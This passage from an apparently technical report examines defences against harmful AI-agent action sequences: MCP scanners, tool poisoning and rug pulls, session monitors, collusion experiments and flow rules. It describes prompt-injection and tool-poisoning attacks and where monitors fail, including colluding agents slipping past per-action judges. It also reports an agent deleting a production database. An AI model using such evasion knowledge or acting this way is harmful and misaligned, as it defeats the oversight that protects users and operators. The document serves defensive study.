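| A local server with tampered code reads a credential and logs it | Extra file reads and writes | Often, to a detector trained on similar attacks |
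| An agent starts thousands of programs | A very large number of system calls | Usually |
| An agent plants a false instruction in its own memory | A write to the memory file | Rarely, because normal updates look similar |
| An agent archives a document, deletes the original and deletes all archives on a local disk | Each file operation, with its path | Rarely, because a normal clean-up looks similar |
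| An agent copies a private local file into a public pull request | A file read and an encrypted connection | Rarely, unless the file is one that the agent should never open |
| An agent reads private files and opens a public pull request, all through a remote server | An encrypted connection | No |

Defenders may also need to monitor the systems an agent acts on rather than the computer it runs on. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, the attackers controlled the agent's computer, but endpoint software on the targets' systems could record the agent testing credentials or creating a hidden account, whether a person or an AI had chosen those actions.

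## What can static analysis find before the agent runs?

Endpoint software has nothing to record until the agent acts. Static analysis can start earlier, while an administrator is still choosing the agent's tools. It can examine the source code of an MCP server, the descriptions of its tools, or the whole set of tools that one agent will have. These would have given different results for the GitHub leak:

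| Target | What a scanner looks for | Likely result for the GitHub leak |
|---|---|---|
| Server source code | Unsafe handling of inputs, or behaviour that contradicts the tool's stated purpose | Nothing relevant, because the server worked as intended |
| Tool descriptions | Hidden instructions, or changes since the user approved the tool | Nothing relevant, because the instructions were in an issue |
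| The agent's set of tools | Combinations that could leak or destroy data | A warning, which would also apply to every harmless session with the same tools |

### Flaws in the source code

Taint analysis, a common method for examining code, marks every value that an outsider could influence and follows it through the program. It raises an alert if a marked value reaches a dangerous operation, such as a shell command, without passing a safety check. In an MCP server, the marked values are the arguments of tool calls, since the model may have copied them from text an outsider wrote.

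*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 39,884 open-source server repositories. It looked for tool arguments that could run unintended commands, redirect the server's web requests or reach files outside the permitted folder. It then had an agent call each suspicious tool to test whether the flaw could be exploited, and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws. One was in the file-writing tool of Bytebot, an agent that operates a computer. The tool inserted the file path into an administrator command without checking it.

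General-purpose scanners can miss such flaws because they don't recognise where outside data enters an MCP server. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) explains that web frameworks such as Flask declare their entry points explicitly, while MCP developers register tools in many ways. A scanner may also handle some programming languages badly. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested nine deliberately vulnerable servers, and a static scanner caught both of those written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript. Running the servers exposed all seven. Nine servers are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the result shows that a clean report may only mean that the scanner couldn't read the code.

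Malicious code needs a different test, because sending data to an outside address is normal for some tools and suspicious for others. Cisco has added a mode to its open-source scanner that traces data through a server's code, then has a language model compare the code's behaviour with the tool's stated purpose. This could catch an email tool that secretly copies every message to an outsider, as Cisco says one has done. It might also catch tampered servers like those in the ACE study, whose hidden file reads never appeared in the agent's transcript. Cisco's announcement gives no error rates.

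Neither method addresses harmful sequences of valid actions. Sun and colleagues don't count a tool as vulnerable if its purpose is to do something powerful, such as running shell commands. This sensible definition excludes tools that work as their developers intended, and the GitHub leak involved only such tools.

### Instructions hidden in a description

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions for the model in a tool's description. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* points out that the client adds descriptions to the model's context as soon as it fetches the tool list. The hidden text can therefore affect the model before there is any tool call for the user to approve.

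CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026) gives an example with two tools. One sends email, and a company has reviewed it thoroughly. The other, from an unrelated server, calculates metrics, but its description contains an instruction to blind-copy an outside address on emailed reports. When the agent later emails a report, it adds that address, even if it has never called the metrics tool. A code scan would find nothing wrong with either tool, and the mail server would receive a valid request from an authorised user.

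Scanners that read tool descriptions have a better chance. Snyk's *Agent Scan*, the successor to Invariant Labs' mcp-scan, searches a computer for agent configurations, connects to the MCP servers listed in them and sends the tool descriptions to Snyk for analysis. According to Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference*, the scanner reports descriptions that refer to another server's tool, so it could catch CrowdStrike's example. It also warns about words such as "important", which honest developers use too.

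Agent Scan has to start a local server to get its descriptions, which means running a program that nobody has yet judged safe. Snyk therefore recommends scanning untrusted servers in a sandbox. Cisco's *MCP Scanner* can also work offline from a saved tool list, which avoids this problem if someone else has produced the list safely. It can check descriptions with fixed text patterns, a language model, Cisco's online service, or any combination of these.

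The available tests of these scanners are not encouraging. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested mcp-scan on 120 generated malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. The scanner flagged four, all of which had poisoned descriptions. Many of the attacks were in other parts of the server, so the test measured the scanner's coverage more than its accuracy on descriptions. Snyk has since extended the scanner.

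Sun and colleagues tested three scanners on 130 servers with known code flaws and 130 without:

| Scanner | What it examined | Harmless servers flagged | Vulnerable servers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | The running server, through test calls | 43.1% | 63.8% |
| Cisco's scanner with a language-model judge | Descriptions and other server metadata | 24.6% | 73.1% |
| VIPER-MCP | Source code, followed by test calls | 0% | 7.7% |

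Cisco's scanner often mistook powerful tools for unsafe ones and missed flaws that were visible only in the code. But Sun and colleagues were testing their own product, VIPER-MCP, against rivals, and they used Cisco's scanner to judge descriptions, not source code. They had originally found 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers with VIPER-MCP. If it found all 67 again, its ten misses were among the other 63, so it missed about 16% of them. The test is still good evidence that code can be unsafe even when its description is harmless.

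### Descriptions that change after approval

A server's operator can offer a harmless tool, wait for users to approve it and then change it. Security researchers call this a rug pull. *ETDI* (2025) describes a wallpaper tool that later starts searching the user's documents for financial information and uploading what it finds. Clients typically don't recheck a tool's full definition after approval, so the user may not see a new approval prompt.

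A scanner can easily detect changes to tool descriptions by saving a hash of each description and comparing it with a new hash at the next scan. Agent Scan warns about changed descriptions, and Trail of Bits recommends alerting users or administrators whenever a server adds a tool or changes a description. Someone still has to decide whether the change is malicious or an ordinary update.

The comparison fails if the server's behaviour changes but its description doesn't. *ProbeID* (2026) reports an experiment that sent identical test calls to 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools' responses changed from those at the start, although every server reported the same version number throughout. The changes weren't necessarily malicious. One tool, for example, returns current conditions, which are supposed to change. But the result shows that an unchanged version number is weak evidence of unchanged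 behaviour.

An administrator can choose a fixed version of the software for a local server. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* explains that servers set to use the latest release may download new code each time the agent loads. An administrator cannot fix the version of a remote server, because its operator can replace the code at any time.

It is also unclear how often to repeat a scan. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked descriptions in an MCP registry for 89 days, but notes that nobody has measured how often the live tools change. A client could avoid choosing an interval by comparing descriptions every time it fetches the tool list.

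### The study of ten development kits

*Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, March 2026) applied static analysis to the software underneath the servers. It compared ten official MCP development kits, each for a different programming language, with 275 clauses of the 2025 specification. Its scanner extracted the relevant functions and the conditions under which each kit called them. A language model then judged whether the kit implemented each clause.

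The scanner found 1,270 cases of a kit not implementing a clause, and classified 1,265 of them as potential security risks. The researchers submitted 26 reports. Maintainers acknowledged 20 and gave five high priority. In one acknowledged flaw, the Python kit did not check that an access token came from the right authorization server before sending it.

The figure of 1,265 is easy to misread. A language model judged which omissions an attacker could exploit, and it classified 99.6% of them as exploitable, so this step filtered out almost nothing. Three experts checked a sample from the earlier step and found that about 14% of the reported omissions were wrong. The acknowledgements are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Yang and colleagues' public reports to the kits' developers left out how an attacker could exploit each omission. The developers were mostly confirming that features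 were missing. However, three reports sent through MCP's private security channel were confirmed.

One confirmed problem involves rug pulls. The specification recommended that servers notify clients when their tool list changes, but the Python kit did not send this notice automatically. Yang and colleagues argue that a malicious server could therefore change a tool's description unnoticed. Fixing the kit would help users of honest servers, but a malicious operator could remove the notice, so the client has to compare current descriptions with earlier ones itself.

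The study looks for departures from the specification, but a harmful sequence can occur without any. The GitHub leak would still have been possible even if every kit had implemented all 275 clauses.

### How a scanner lists possible sequences

To find harmful combinations, a scanner has to consider what each tool can do alongside the others. Invariant Labs (2025) calls its method toxic-flow analysis. A toxic flow is a sequence of tool calls that could cause harm even though each tool is harmless individually. The analysis works roughly as follows:

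1. The scanner lists the tools from all the servers connected to an agent.
2. It labels each tool according to whether it takes in untrusted text, reads private data, sends data out or can do irreversible damage.
3. It builds a graph of the order in which the agent could call the tools.
4. It searches the graph for dangerous combinations and ranks them.

To find possible data leaks, the scanner looks for the lethal trifecta of exposure to untrusted text, access to private data and a way to send data out. One tool can provide more than one of these. For example, a tool that reads a mailbox takes in text from strangers and exposes private messages.

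The scanner also reports destructive flows, which need only untrusted text and a tool that can cause permanent damage. This definition covers a stranger's message that makes an agent delete files. Like Meta's Rule of Two, it doesn't cover the document example or accidental damage. Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* (2026) describes such an accident at Replit, where a coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025 without any attacker. A scan could have identified the deletion tool as dangerous, but not because of untrusted text.

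### A worked example with 240 combinations

Suppose an agent has 19 tools: 6 that take in untrusted text, 8 that read private data and 5 that send data out. A leak needs one of each, so there are 6 × 8 × 5 = 240 combinations. The sending call must come last, but the other two can come in either order, so there are 480 possible sequences of three calls.

With 19 tools, there are 19³ = 6,859 possible sequences of three calls, and the analysis has narrowed them down to 7%. Real sessions can be much longer, with any number of harmless calls between the important ones, so the combination of powers is more useful to a scanner than a list of exact sequences.

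Nearly all uses of these 240 combinations would be harmless. A customer-service agent's job, for instance, is to read a message from a stranger, look up the person's order and send a reply, so it uses all three powers in almost every session.

The scan gives one result for each set of tools, so an administrator who used it to judge sessions would have to flag either every session with those tools or none. Recall and the false positive rate would then both be 100% or both be zero. Per-call checks have the same weakness, but for a single call rather than a whole configuration.

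### How common are these combinations?

Noma Security, which sells security products for AI agents, found that half of the MCP servers that can communicate externally also take in untrusted input and access sensitive data, Help Net Security reports. Installing one of these servers gives an agent all three capabilities. In the worked example, the 19 tools could come from several servers, none of which has all three capabilities on its own.

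This figure comes from Noma, a vendor that benefits if the risk looks large. It is also half of the servers that can communicate externally, not half of all servers. According to Security Boulevard, Noma analysed hundreds of popular servers and Skills, which are files of instructions for agents, and sorted their abilities into eight risk categories. It classed 76% of MCP servers in organisations as having high-risk capabilities, though the most common category was the ability to change data, which many useful tools need.

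*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers from public MCP platforms and found that 8.7% of the tools and 27.2% of the servers could contribute to a leak of private data. These percentages are lower than Noma's, but they can't be compared directly because the two studies address different questions and use different samples and definitions. Zhao and colleagues stress that an attacker can combine tools from several servers, so a low percentage for individual servers is a poor guide to the risk for an agent connected to ten of them. Neither study measures how often anyone exploits these combinations.

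### What remains unknown until the agent runs

A scanner runs before the user makes a request, so it can't check a sequence of actions against what the user asked for. The sequence in the GitHub leak, for example, would have been legitimate if the user had asked the agent to publish an extract from a private file.

Static analysis also doesn't have the data that the agent will read, so it has to give a file-reading tool one label for all files. A stranger can post a malicious issue after the scan has finished, without changing any tool or its description.

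Finally, the model chooses its calls during the session, and it might ignore an injected instruction in one session and follow it in the next. So the scanner can show that a path exists, but it can't determine beforehand whether the agent will take it.

A command shell with internet access can, on its own, download untrusted text, read private files and send data out. A coding agent with such a shell could therefore always leak data, whichever MCP servers the user adds.

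### Removing tools and deciding what to watch

The most direct use of a scan is to remove tools that the agent doesn't need. In the worked example, removing one tool has these effects:

| Tool removed | Combinations eliminated | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| One that sends data out | 6 × 8 = 48 | 192 |
| One that takes in untrusted text | 8 × 5 = 40 | 200 |
| One that reads private data | 6 × 5 = 30 | 210 |

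Removing a tool from the smallest group eliminates the most combinations. But an attacker needs only one, so the number of combinations is a poor measure of risk. A tool that can email anyone is more dangerous than one that posts to an internal channel, even if each appears in 48 combinations. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* suggests ranking flows by the sensitivity of the data, the ease of the attack and the destination. An administrator can rule out this kind of leak completely only by removing every tool in one group or by dividing the tools between agents so that no agent has tools from all three.

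For tools that the agent needs, the labels can help the host decide what to log. A scan can identify which tools take in untrusted text or read private data, so the host can save their responses from the start instead of waiting until a session looks suspicious. The host can keep only metadata for a calculator or calendar lookup that plays no part in a dangerous combination.

Snyk also proposes using the results to choose which flows to block while the agent is running. Both uses require a current scan. If a user adds a sixth tool that can send data out, the agent in the example gains another 48 combinations, and a monitor using the old labels may miss the new tool.

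## How well do monitors that read the whole session detect attacks?

In published tests, the best session monitors catch more than 90% of attacks, but they also flag far too many harmless sessions for a security team to check. These monitors assess what the agent did, so they can distinguish between sessions that use the same tools, whereas a scan of the tools gives the same warning for every such session.

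### Learning what is normal

The idea of judging a series of actions is much older than AI agents. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, recorded the system calls that a program makes in normal use and looked for unfamiliar patterns in later runs. Suppose a normal run makes these eight calls:

```text
open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close
```

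The method pairs each call with the calls one, two and three places after it. For example, the call directly after `open` can be `read` or `getrlimit`. If a later run has `open` where the earlier run had its second `mmap`, four of its pairs are new, such as `open` directly followed by `open`. A run of eight calls has 18 pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

Forrest and colleagues tried this on sendmail, a program that delivers email. Their 112 test messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different pairs, and hardly any new pairs appeared after the first 3,000 calls. During attacks on sendmail, between 0.3% and 4.2% of the pairs were unfamiliar. They didn't set a threshold for raising an alarm or measure false alarms on a busy mail server.

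The method worked because sendmail's developers had fixed the order of its calls in the code. An agent's model chooses each call during the run, so even normal runs often contain unfamiliar patterns. When Chen and colleagues tested detectors on an agent's computer, STIDE, a descendant of the 1996 method, flagged 58 of 60 normal runs. The 1996 method also ignored the calls' arguments, and Forrest and colleagues expected it to miss attacks that produce only normal calls, as a harmful sequence typically does.

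Most newer monitors use a classifier trained on labelled sessions, a model of the stages of an attack, or a language model that reads the session record.

### A classifier trained on labelled sessions

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tested the first approach on MCP tool calls. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions from 80 tasks, such as managing files, calendars and databases. The attacks alter what the agent sends to a tool, what the tool returns, or both (82% of cases). For instance, an attacker might replace a file path or change the result of a safety check from "true" to "false".

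Zavrak's detector turns each session into a graph. Every tool call is a point, and links join consecutive calls and calls that seem to share data. The detector describes each call in one of two ways:

- With metadata, it uses the tool's name, the length of the response and a number computed from the arguments.
- With content, a small language model converts the first 512 characters of the arguments and of the response into 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

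A graph neural network then combines each call's description with those of its neighbours and gives the session a score. Zavrak also tried simpler classifiers that receive no graph, only the average and the maximum of each of the 768 numbers over the session. These are the average scores from three runs:

| Detector | Input | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE, a graph neural network | Metadata | 0.640 |
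| GraphSAGE | Content | 0.917 |
| Neural network without the graph | Content | 0.896 |
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical method | Content | 0.917 |
| Random forest, which combines many decision trees | Content | 0.974 |
| XGBoost | Content | 0.975 |

Content made a much larger difference than the choice of network. The exact gain is uncertain because the metadata score varied widely between runs, and because the paper attributes the metadata score of 0.640 to GraphSAGE in one place and to GAT, a different graph network, in another. GAT scored 0.891 with content, so the gain is at least 25 percentage points whichever network scored 0.640.

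This is a problem for a company that keeps OpenTelemetry's default settings, which leave out the text of tool calls. A monitor reading those records would have little more than the metadata on which Zavrak scored 0.640. The company would have to collect the content, including all the private data in it, before this kind of detector could work well.

### Scores that depend on familiar tasks

Researchers often train a detector on a random part of a dataset and test it on the rest. With RAS-Eval, this puts sessions from the same task in both parts. Different tasks use different tools, so the detector can learn which tasks tend to appear among the attacks without learning what an attack looks like.

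Zavrak measured the effect by repeating the test with no tasks in common between training and testing:

| Input | Same tasks in training and test | Different tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 | 0.258 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 | 0.101 |

A detector that used metadata and appeared to perform well was mostly recognising tasks rather than attacks. The scores in the earlier table don't have this problem because they use the stricter division. A company that sees an AUROC of 0.99 in a product brochure should ask which division the vendor used.

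Even in the stricter test, a detector that reads content may partly be recognising one model's way of writing. All the attacks in RAS-Eval ran on glm-4-flash, while the harmless sessions came from eight models. Zavrak checked that metadata could not identify the model, but content still might. Testing only on glm-4-flash sessions would remove the problem, but the dataset has too few harmless ones.

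### Where the classifier struggled

GraphSAGE caught 86.9% of the attacks that altered both a tool's input and its output, but only 36.8% of those that altered just the input. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from 57 attacks in a single run, but the drop makes sense, since replacing one file path with another barely changes the meaning of the text. This weakness is worrying because in the document example, all the tool responses are genuine and the harm lies in what the agent asks the tools to do.

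Results were also worse on ATBench, a dataset of 999 sessions with 2,084 different tools. Its attacks include injected instructions and attempts by users to talk the model out of its safety rules. XGBoost's AUROC fell to 0.758, its recall was 64.3%, and it flagged 27.4% of harmless sessions. Half of the sessions have at most two or three calls, so the detector has less information about each one.

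Zavrak then merged both datasets and added 832 harmless sessions from a third. XGBoost scored 0.986, but this score is of little use. The third dataset contained no attacks, so the detector could learn to treat anything in that dataset's style as harmless.

This approach also needs labelled attacks for training. A graph network reached an AUROC of 0.800 when trained with 10% of the RAS-Eval labels and 0.944 with all of them. Most companies have no collection of real attacks on their own agents, so they would have to stage some or rely on someone else's.

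### A model of attack stages

ChainWatch, the design by Narayan and colleagues, is designed to estimate how far an attack has progressed, rather than whether the session as a whole resembles known attacks. It would run as a proxy between the client and the MCP servers, so it would receive every MCP call and response but not the use of built-in tools. The design is untested. Narayan and colleagues found no labelled sessions suitable for a real test, so they traced five published attacks through it by hand, using illustrative values.

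The design has six stages:

1. Reconnaissance, when the attacker finds out which tools are available.
2. Trust building, when the calls look ordinary.
3. Injection, when instructions appear in a tool's output or description.
4. Escalation, when the agent moves on to more sensitive data or starts to change things.
5. Lateral movement, when the attack spreads to other servers or agents.
6. Exfiltration, when data leaves.

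ChainWatch estimates which stage each call belongs to using a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of a process whose stages can't be observed directly. The model combines the chance of moving from one stage to another with the chance of seeing a certain kind of call in each stage. ChainWatch describes each call with 20 numbers, which cover the type of tool, the sensitivity of the arguments, the movement of data, the timing and signs of tampering in the output.

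Suppose the agent reads a private file, and the model has to choose between trust building and escalation. With invented probabilities, the calculation could look like this:

| Stage of the previous call | Score for trust building | Score for escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust building | 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03 |
| Injection | 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 | 0.50 × 0.3 = 0.15 |

The first number in each product is the chance of moving to that stage, and the second is the chance of seeing a file read there. The same file read counts as ordinary after ordinary calls and as escalation after an injection, a distinction that a per-call check can't make.

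Five rules then examine the stages of the last ten calls:

| Rule | Pattern | Response |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Access to sensitive data directly after reconnaissance | Warning |
| R2 | Sensitive data moving while the agent uses two or more servers | Warning |
| R3 | A read at a late stage, then a call within five steps that sends the data out | Block the call |
| R4 | A jump of two or more stages | Warning |
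| R5 | A change to configuration at stage 4 or later | Block the call |

In Narayan and colleagues' version of the GitHub leak, the agent first lists the repositories, which is stage 1. It then reads the issue, which is stage 3 because the text contains instructions. Reading the private file is stage 4, and opening the pull request is stage 6. R3 would block the pull request, so the private data would not become public.

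Under its definition, R4 should already warn when the agent reads the issue, because that call jumps from stage 1 to stage 3, but the walk-through doesn't mention this warning. In another example, R4 raises a critical alert, although it is defined as a warning. Running the software would probably have exposed both mistakes.

The more serious doubt is about false alarms. All six stages belong to an attack, so the model has no stage for ordinary work. A programmer might ask the agent to fix a bug described in an issue that includes commands to reproduce it. The agent would read the source file and open a pull request with a corrected version. The commands could look like injected instructions, and the pull request would contain text from the file, so R3 could block this session for the same reasons as the leak.

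The document example has the opposite problem, because none of the five rules covers destroyed data. Compressing a file and deleting others doesn't send data out or change any configuration. The rules would need an addition to cover sabotage and accidents.

### A language model reads the record

A language model can check the session record for attacks without anyone having to define stages or features first. Del Rosario (2025), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model to detect attacks this way. The 80,851 training examples came from security datasets and from synthetic OpenTelemetry traces written by another language model.

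The trained model answered 74.3% of 70 multiple-choice questions about security correctly, up from 42.9% before training. Del Rosario then gave it 30 traces to classify as benign, suspicious or malicious:

| Actual trace | Called malicious | Called suspicious | Called benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 attacks | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 harmless workflows | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The published false positive rate of 66.7% includes only harmless traces that the model called malicious, of which there were ten. With so few traces, the true rate could plausibly be between about 42% and 85%. If "suspicious" also counts as an alarm, the model flagged all 30 traces and was useless as a filter. It mistook a database query followed by an emailed PDF report for data theft, and a routine disk space check for an attempt to exhaust the system.

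Del Rosario blames the training data, which contained many attacks and few harmless workflows. The results were identical with a longer prompt that included an example of each kind and a statement that most business workflows are harmless. Del Rosario concludes that prompts can't correct this bias. That may be true of this model, but a test of one prompt on 30 traces is too small to show it in general.

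### Rules learned from normal sessions

Other language models do much better, especially if they receive rules about what the agent normally does. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, developed a system that learns such rules from tool calls recorded at a gateway. One of their test agents works for a clinic. It looks up a patient's symptoms, recommends a department and fetches that department's checklist. TraceAegis monitors it in four steps:

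1. It arranges the tools in levels, based on their order in normal sessions. Tools that can appear in either order share a level.
2. It splits each session into short units, such as looking up a symptom and then going to orthopaedics.
3. A language model summarises when each unit is appropriate. For example, knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.
4. When a new session arrives, TraceAegis checks whether its units have occurred before and, if so, whether their conditions hold.

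The researchers built a dataset with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions each for the clinic agent and an agent that handles purchase requests. Half of the abnormal sessions have an unfamiliar order of calls. The others have a familiar order but the wrong content, such as sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

They compared TraceAegis with language models that judged the sessions directly. The paper doesn't give false positive rates, but they can be worked out from its precision, recall and accuracy figures, which fit a test with 300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions. For the clinic agent, the results were as follows:

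| Language model | Recall, judging directly | False positive rate | Recall with TraceAegis | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.7% | 2% | 97.0% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.7% | 5% | 96.3% | 3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.8% | 12% | 96.7% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.3% | 16% | 94.0% | 16% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.0% | 52% | 93.3% | 36% |

The learned rules raised recall for every model but didn't always reduce false alarms. With GPT-OSS-120B, the false positive rate rose from about 2% to 8%. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models might benefit less from the rules.

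Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities, while an internal team attacked the agent. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 sessions in which the team had disrupted the order of steps, for example by making the agent write its report before it had finished testing. The paper gives no false positive rate for this trial.

These results are encouraging for agents with a fixed job. The clinic agent and the vulnerability finder follow nearly the same steps every time, so steps in a new order are a useful warning. They are a less useful warning for a general coding agent, which often works in a new order. TraceAegis also never discards a relationship it has learned, so if the sessions it learns from include an attack, TraceAegis will keep treating the attack's pattern as normal.

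### Does a record of earlier calls help the judge?

If the rest of the session matters, a judge that can read earlier calls should do better than one that can't. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a test framework for groups of agents that work together, includes a similar comparison. Two of its defences use a language model to approve or block each action. The "monitor" receives only the current action, while the "guardian" also receives the history.

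In one experiment, several coding agents fixed bugs in the same software project, and one of them secretly tried to insert a vulnerability. In another, two agents colluded. The table gives the share of tasks in which the attack succeeded:

| Defence | One compromised agent | Two colluding agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Monitor without history | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian with history | 12% | 34% |

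Reading the session history made no measurable difference. The guardian and the monitor both stopped most attacks by a single agent, but neither helped against collusion. Their results were also nearly equal in two tests with openly harmful requests.

Hagag and colleagues explain the collusion result by saying that each agent's actions can look harmless individually. This fits the argument about per-call checks, but the guardian saw more than one call and still failed. It may have failed because it had to judge one action at a time and never judged the agents' joint work. ORBIT doesn't include a monitor that judges joint work, so the experiment can't show whether one would have caught the colluding agents. The ACE study can't show this either, because King and colleagues limited it to one agent and one completed session.

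The attacks in ORBIT followed fixed templates, and the researchers warn that this probably makes the defences look better than they are. The monitor was a small model, GPT-5 Nano, overseeing the larger GPT-5.4.

### Does the order of calls matter?

Zavrak's best detectors ignored the order of calls. On RAS-Eval, XGBoost beat every graph network using only averages and maximums, which stay the same however the calls are arranged. In the ACE study, XGBoost also got useful results from counts and totals of system calls. These results don't prove that order carries little information.

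Doing well on RAS-Eval is not enough to show that a detector can recognize harmful sequences, because most of the attacks tamper with the text of individual calls. A falsified response can look strange wherever it appears in the session, so a detector can do well without knowing what came before.

An order-blind detector also can't be trained to distinguish sessions that differ only in the order of their actions. The document example would be harmless if the agent deleted the archives first instead of last. If the tools return the same confirmations in both orders, XGBoost receives the same numbers for both sessions and has to give them the same score.

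The graph networks did not test the effect of order fairly either. Zavrak's graph stores each link in both directions, so it shows which calls were adjacent but not which came first. The links for shared data are also crude, because the software checks only whether text from the beginning of a response appears in a later call, and it skips responses longer than 1,000 characters. If the agent copied a salary from the middle of a long private file, the graph would contain no shared-data link between reading the file and publishing the salary.

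TraceAegis gives some evidence that the order of actions helps detection. When Liu and colleagues turned off the conditions on content and kept the workflow structure, the system's F1 score with DeepSeek-V3 fell only from 0.965 to 0.908. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are real. But half of the abnormal sessions were designed to have an unfamiliar order, and the job they tested has an unusually predictable one.

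TraceAegis could easily miss the document example. If an agent sometimes compresses files before deleting others and sometimes afterwards, TraceAegis places the two tools on the same level and treats their order as interchangeable. It would then detect the harmful sequence only if a language model had written a condition about last copies.

A better test would use pairs of sessions with the same calls, where only the order of the calls or the origin of the data makes one session harmful. None of these datasets consists mainly of such pairs. Researchers could take the harmful sessions from STAC, whose chains consist mostly of harmless-looking calls, but they would have to write the matching harmless ones. ACE can't supply such pairs because the agent refused its two chained attacks.

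### Ten attacks in 100,000 sessions

All of these test sets contain a far higher share of attacks than a company would normally face. In RAS-Eval, 86% of the sessions are attacks. If attacks are rare, even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than real ones.

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, and ten of them are attacks. The company uses Zavrak's XGBoost detector, which had a recall of 0.927 and a false positive rate of 0.071 on RAS-Eval:

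- Real detections: 10 × 0.927 = 9.3
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.071 = about 7,100
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.3 / (9.3 + 7,100) = 0.13%

An analyst would have to check about 770 alarms to find one attack. At five minutes per alarm, checking the day's alarms would take roughly 590 hours.

The same calculation with the other published rates gives these results:

| Detector and test | Attacks caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Alarms per real attack |
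|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3, clinic agent | 9.6 | 3,300 | 350 |
| XGBoost, RAS-Eval | 9.3 | 7,100 | 770 |
| XGBoost, ATBench | 6.4 | 27,400 | 4,300 |
| Del Rosario's language model, 30 traces | 6.0 | 66,700 | 11,000 |

The rows are not a ranking, since each detector faced a different test. But even the most favourable one would overwhelm a security team.

For half of its alarms to be real, the XGBoost detector could raise only about nine false alarms in 99,990 harmless sessions, a false positive rate of 0.009%. The measured rate is almost 800 times higher. Better recall would hardly help, because even if the detector caught all ten attacks, the permitted rate would rise only to 0.010%.

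Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about earlier security software. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare attacks are. Axelsson assumed a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to attacks. Even a detector that catches all 20 can raise no more than one false alarm per 100,000 records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one false alarm per 1,000 records, only about 2% of the alarms are real, and Axelsson expected staff to have stopped paying attention by then.

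A session monitor makes one decision per session, so it has far fewer chances to be wrong than a monitor that judges every action. In ORBIT, the monitor without history blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks. An error rate of only 1.6% per action would produce this result if each task took 20 actions and the errors were independent. The agents usually recovered by trying again, so they completed about as many tasks as before. Hagag and colleagues could remove the false alarms by making the monitor less strict, but the compromised agent's success rate then rose from 12% to 30%.

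A company can also reduce alarms by monitoring fewer sessions. Suppose only 5,000 of the 100,000 sessions combine untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out, and that all ten attacks are among them. With the same error rates, the detector would raise about 350 false alarms, and one alarm in 39 would be real. This estimate is optimistic because harmless sessions that combine all three look more like attacks than the average session. Monitoring only these sessions would also exclude sabotage and accidents such as the document example.

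The existing datasets are too small to confirm a false positive rate of 0.009%. A detector would have to process about 32,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm before a tester could be 95% confident that its rate was that low. RAS-Eval has 605 harmless sessions in total, and the TraceAegis results are consistent with a test of 300 harmless sessions per agent.

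## Can rules about data flow and order block a harmful sequence?

A flow rule can block the GitHub leak without recognising it as an attack, because it only has to forbid a combination of actions, such as posting in public after reading private data. Session monitors must find a few attacks among thousands of harmless sessions, which is much harder. But a flow rule also blocks harmless sessions that contain the forbidden combination, and it fails if the agent has a route the rule doesn't cover.

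### Rules that depend on history

Brewer and Nash described an early rule of this kind, for consultants who advise competing companies, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989). A consultant may begin with any company's files, but after opening one bank's files, she may not open a rival bank's. She may still open an oil company's files. A fixed list of permissions can't express this rule, because the files she may open next depend on those she has already opened.

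The policy also restricts writing. Otherwise, the consultant could copy the bank's secrets into the oil company's files, where a colleague who advises the rival bank could read them.

Invariant Labs' limit of one repository per session works similarly. The agent may open any repository first, but it can't then open another. In the GitHub test it opened the public repository first, so the limit would have stopped it from reading the private ones.

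Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives such rules a general form, the security automaton. An automaton is always in one of several states. Each action either moves it to another state, leaves it where it is, or is forbidden in that state. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The equivalent rule for an agent, "no public posting after reading private data", needs two states:

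```text
                 read private data
    +------+ -----------------------> +------------+
    | OPEN |                          | RESTRICTED |
    +------+                          +------------+
    any other action:                 public post: BLOCK
    stay in OPEN                      any other action: stay in RESTRICTED
```

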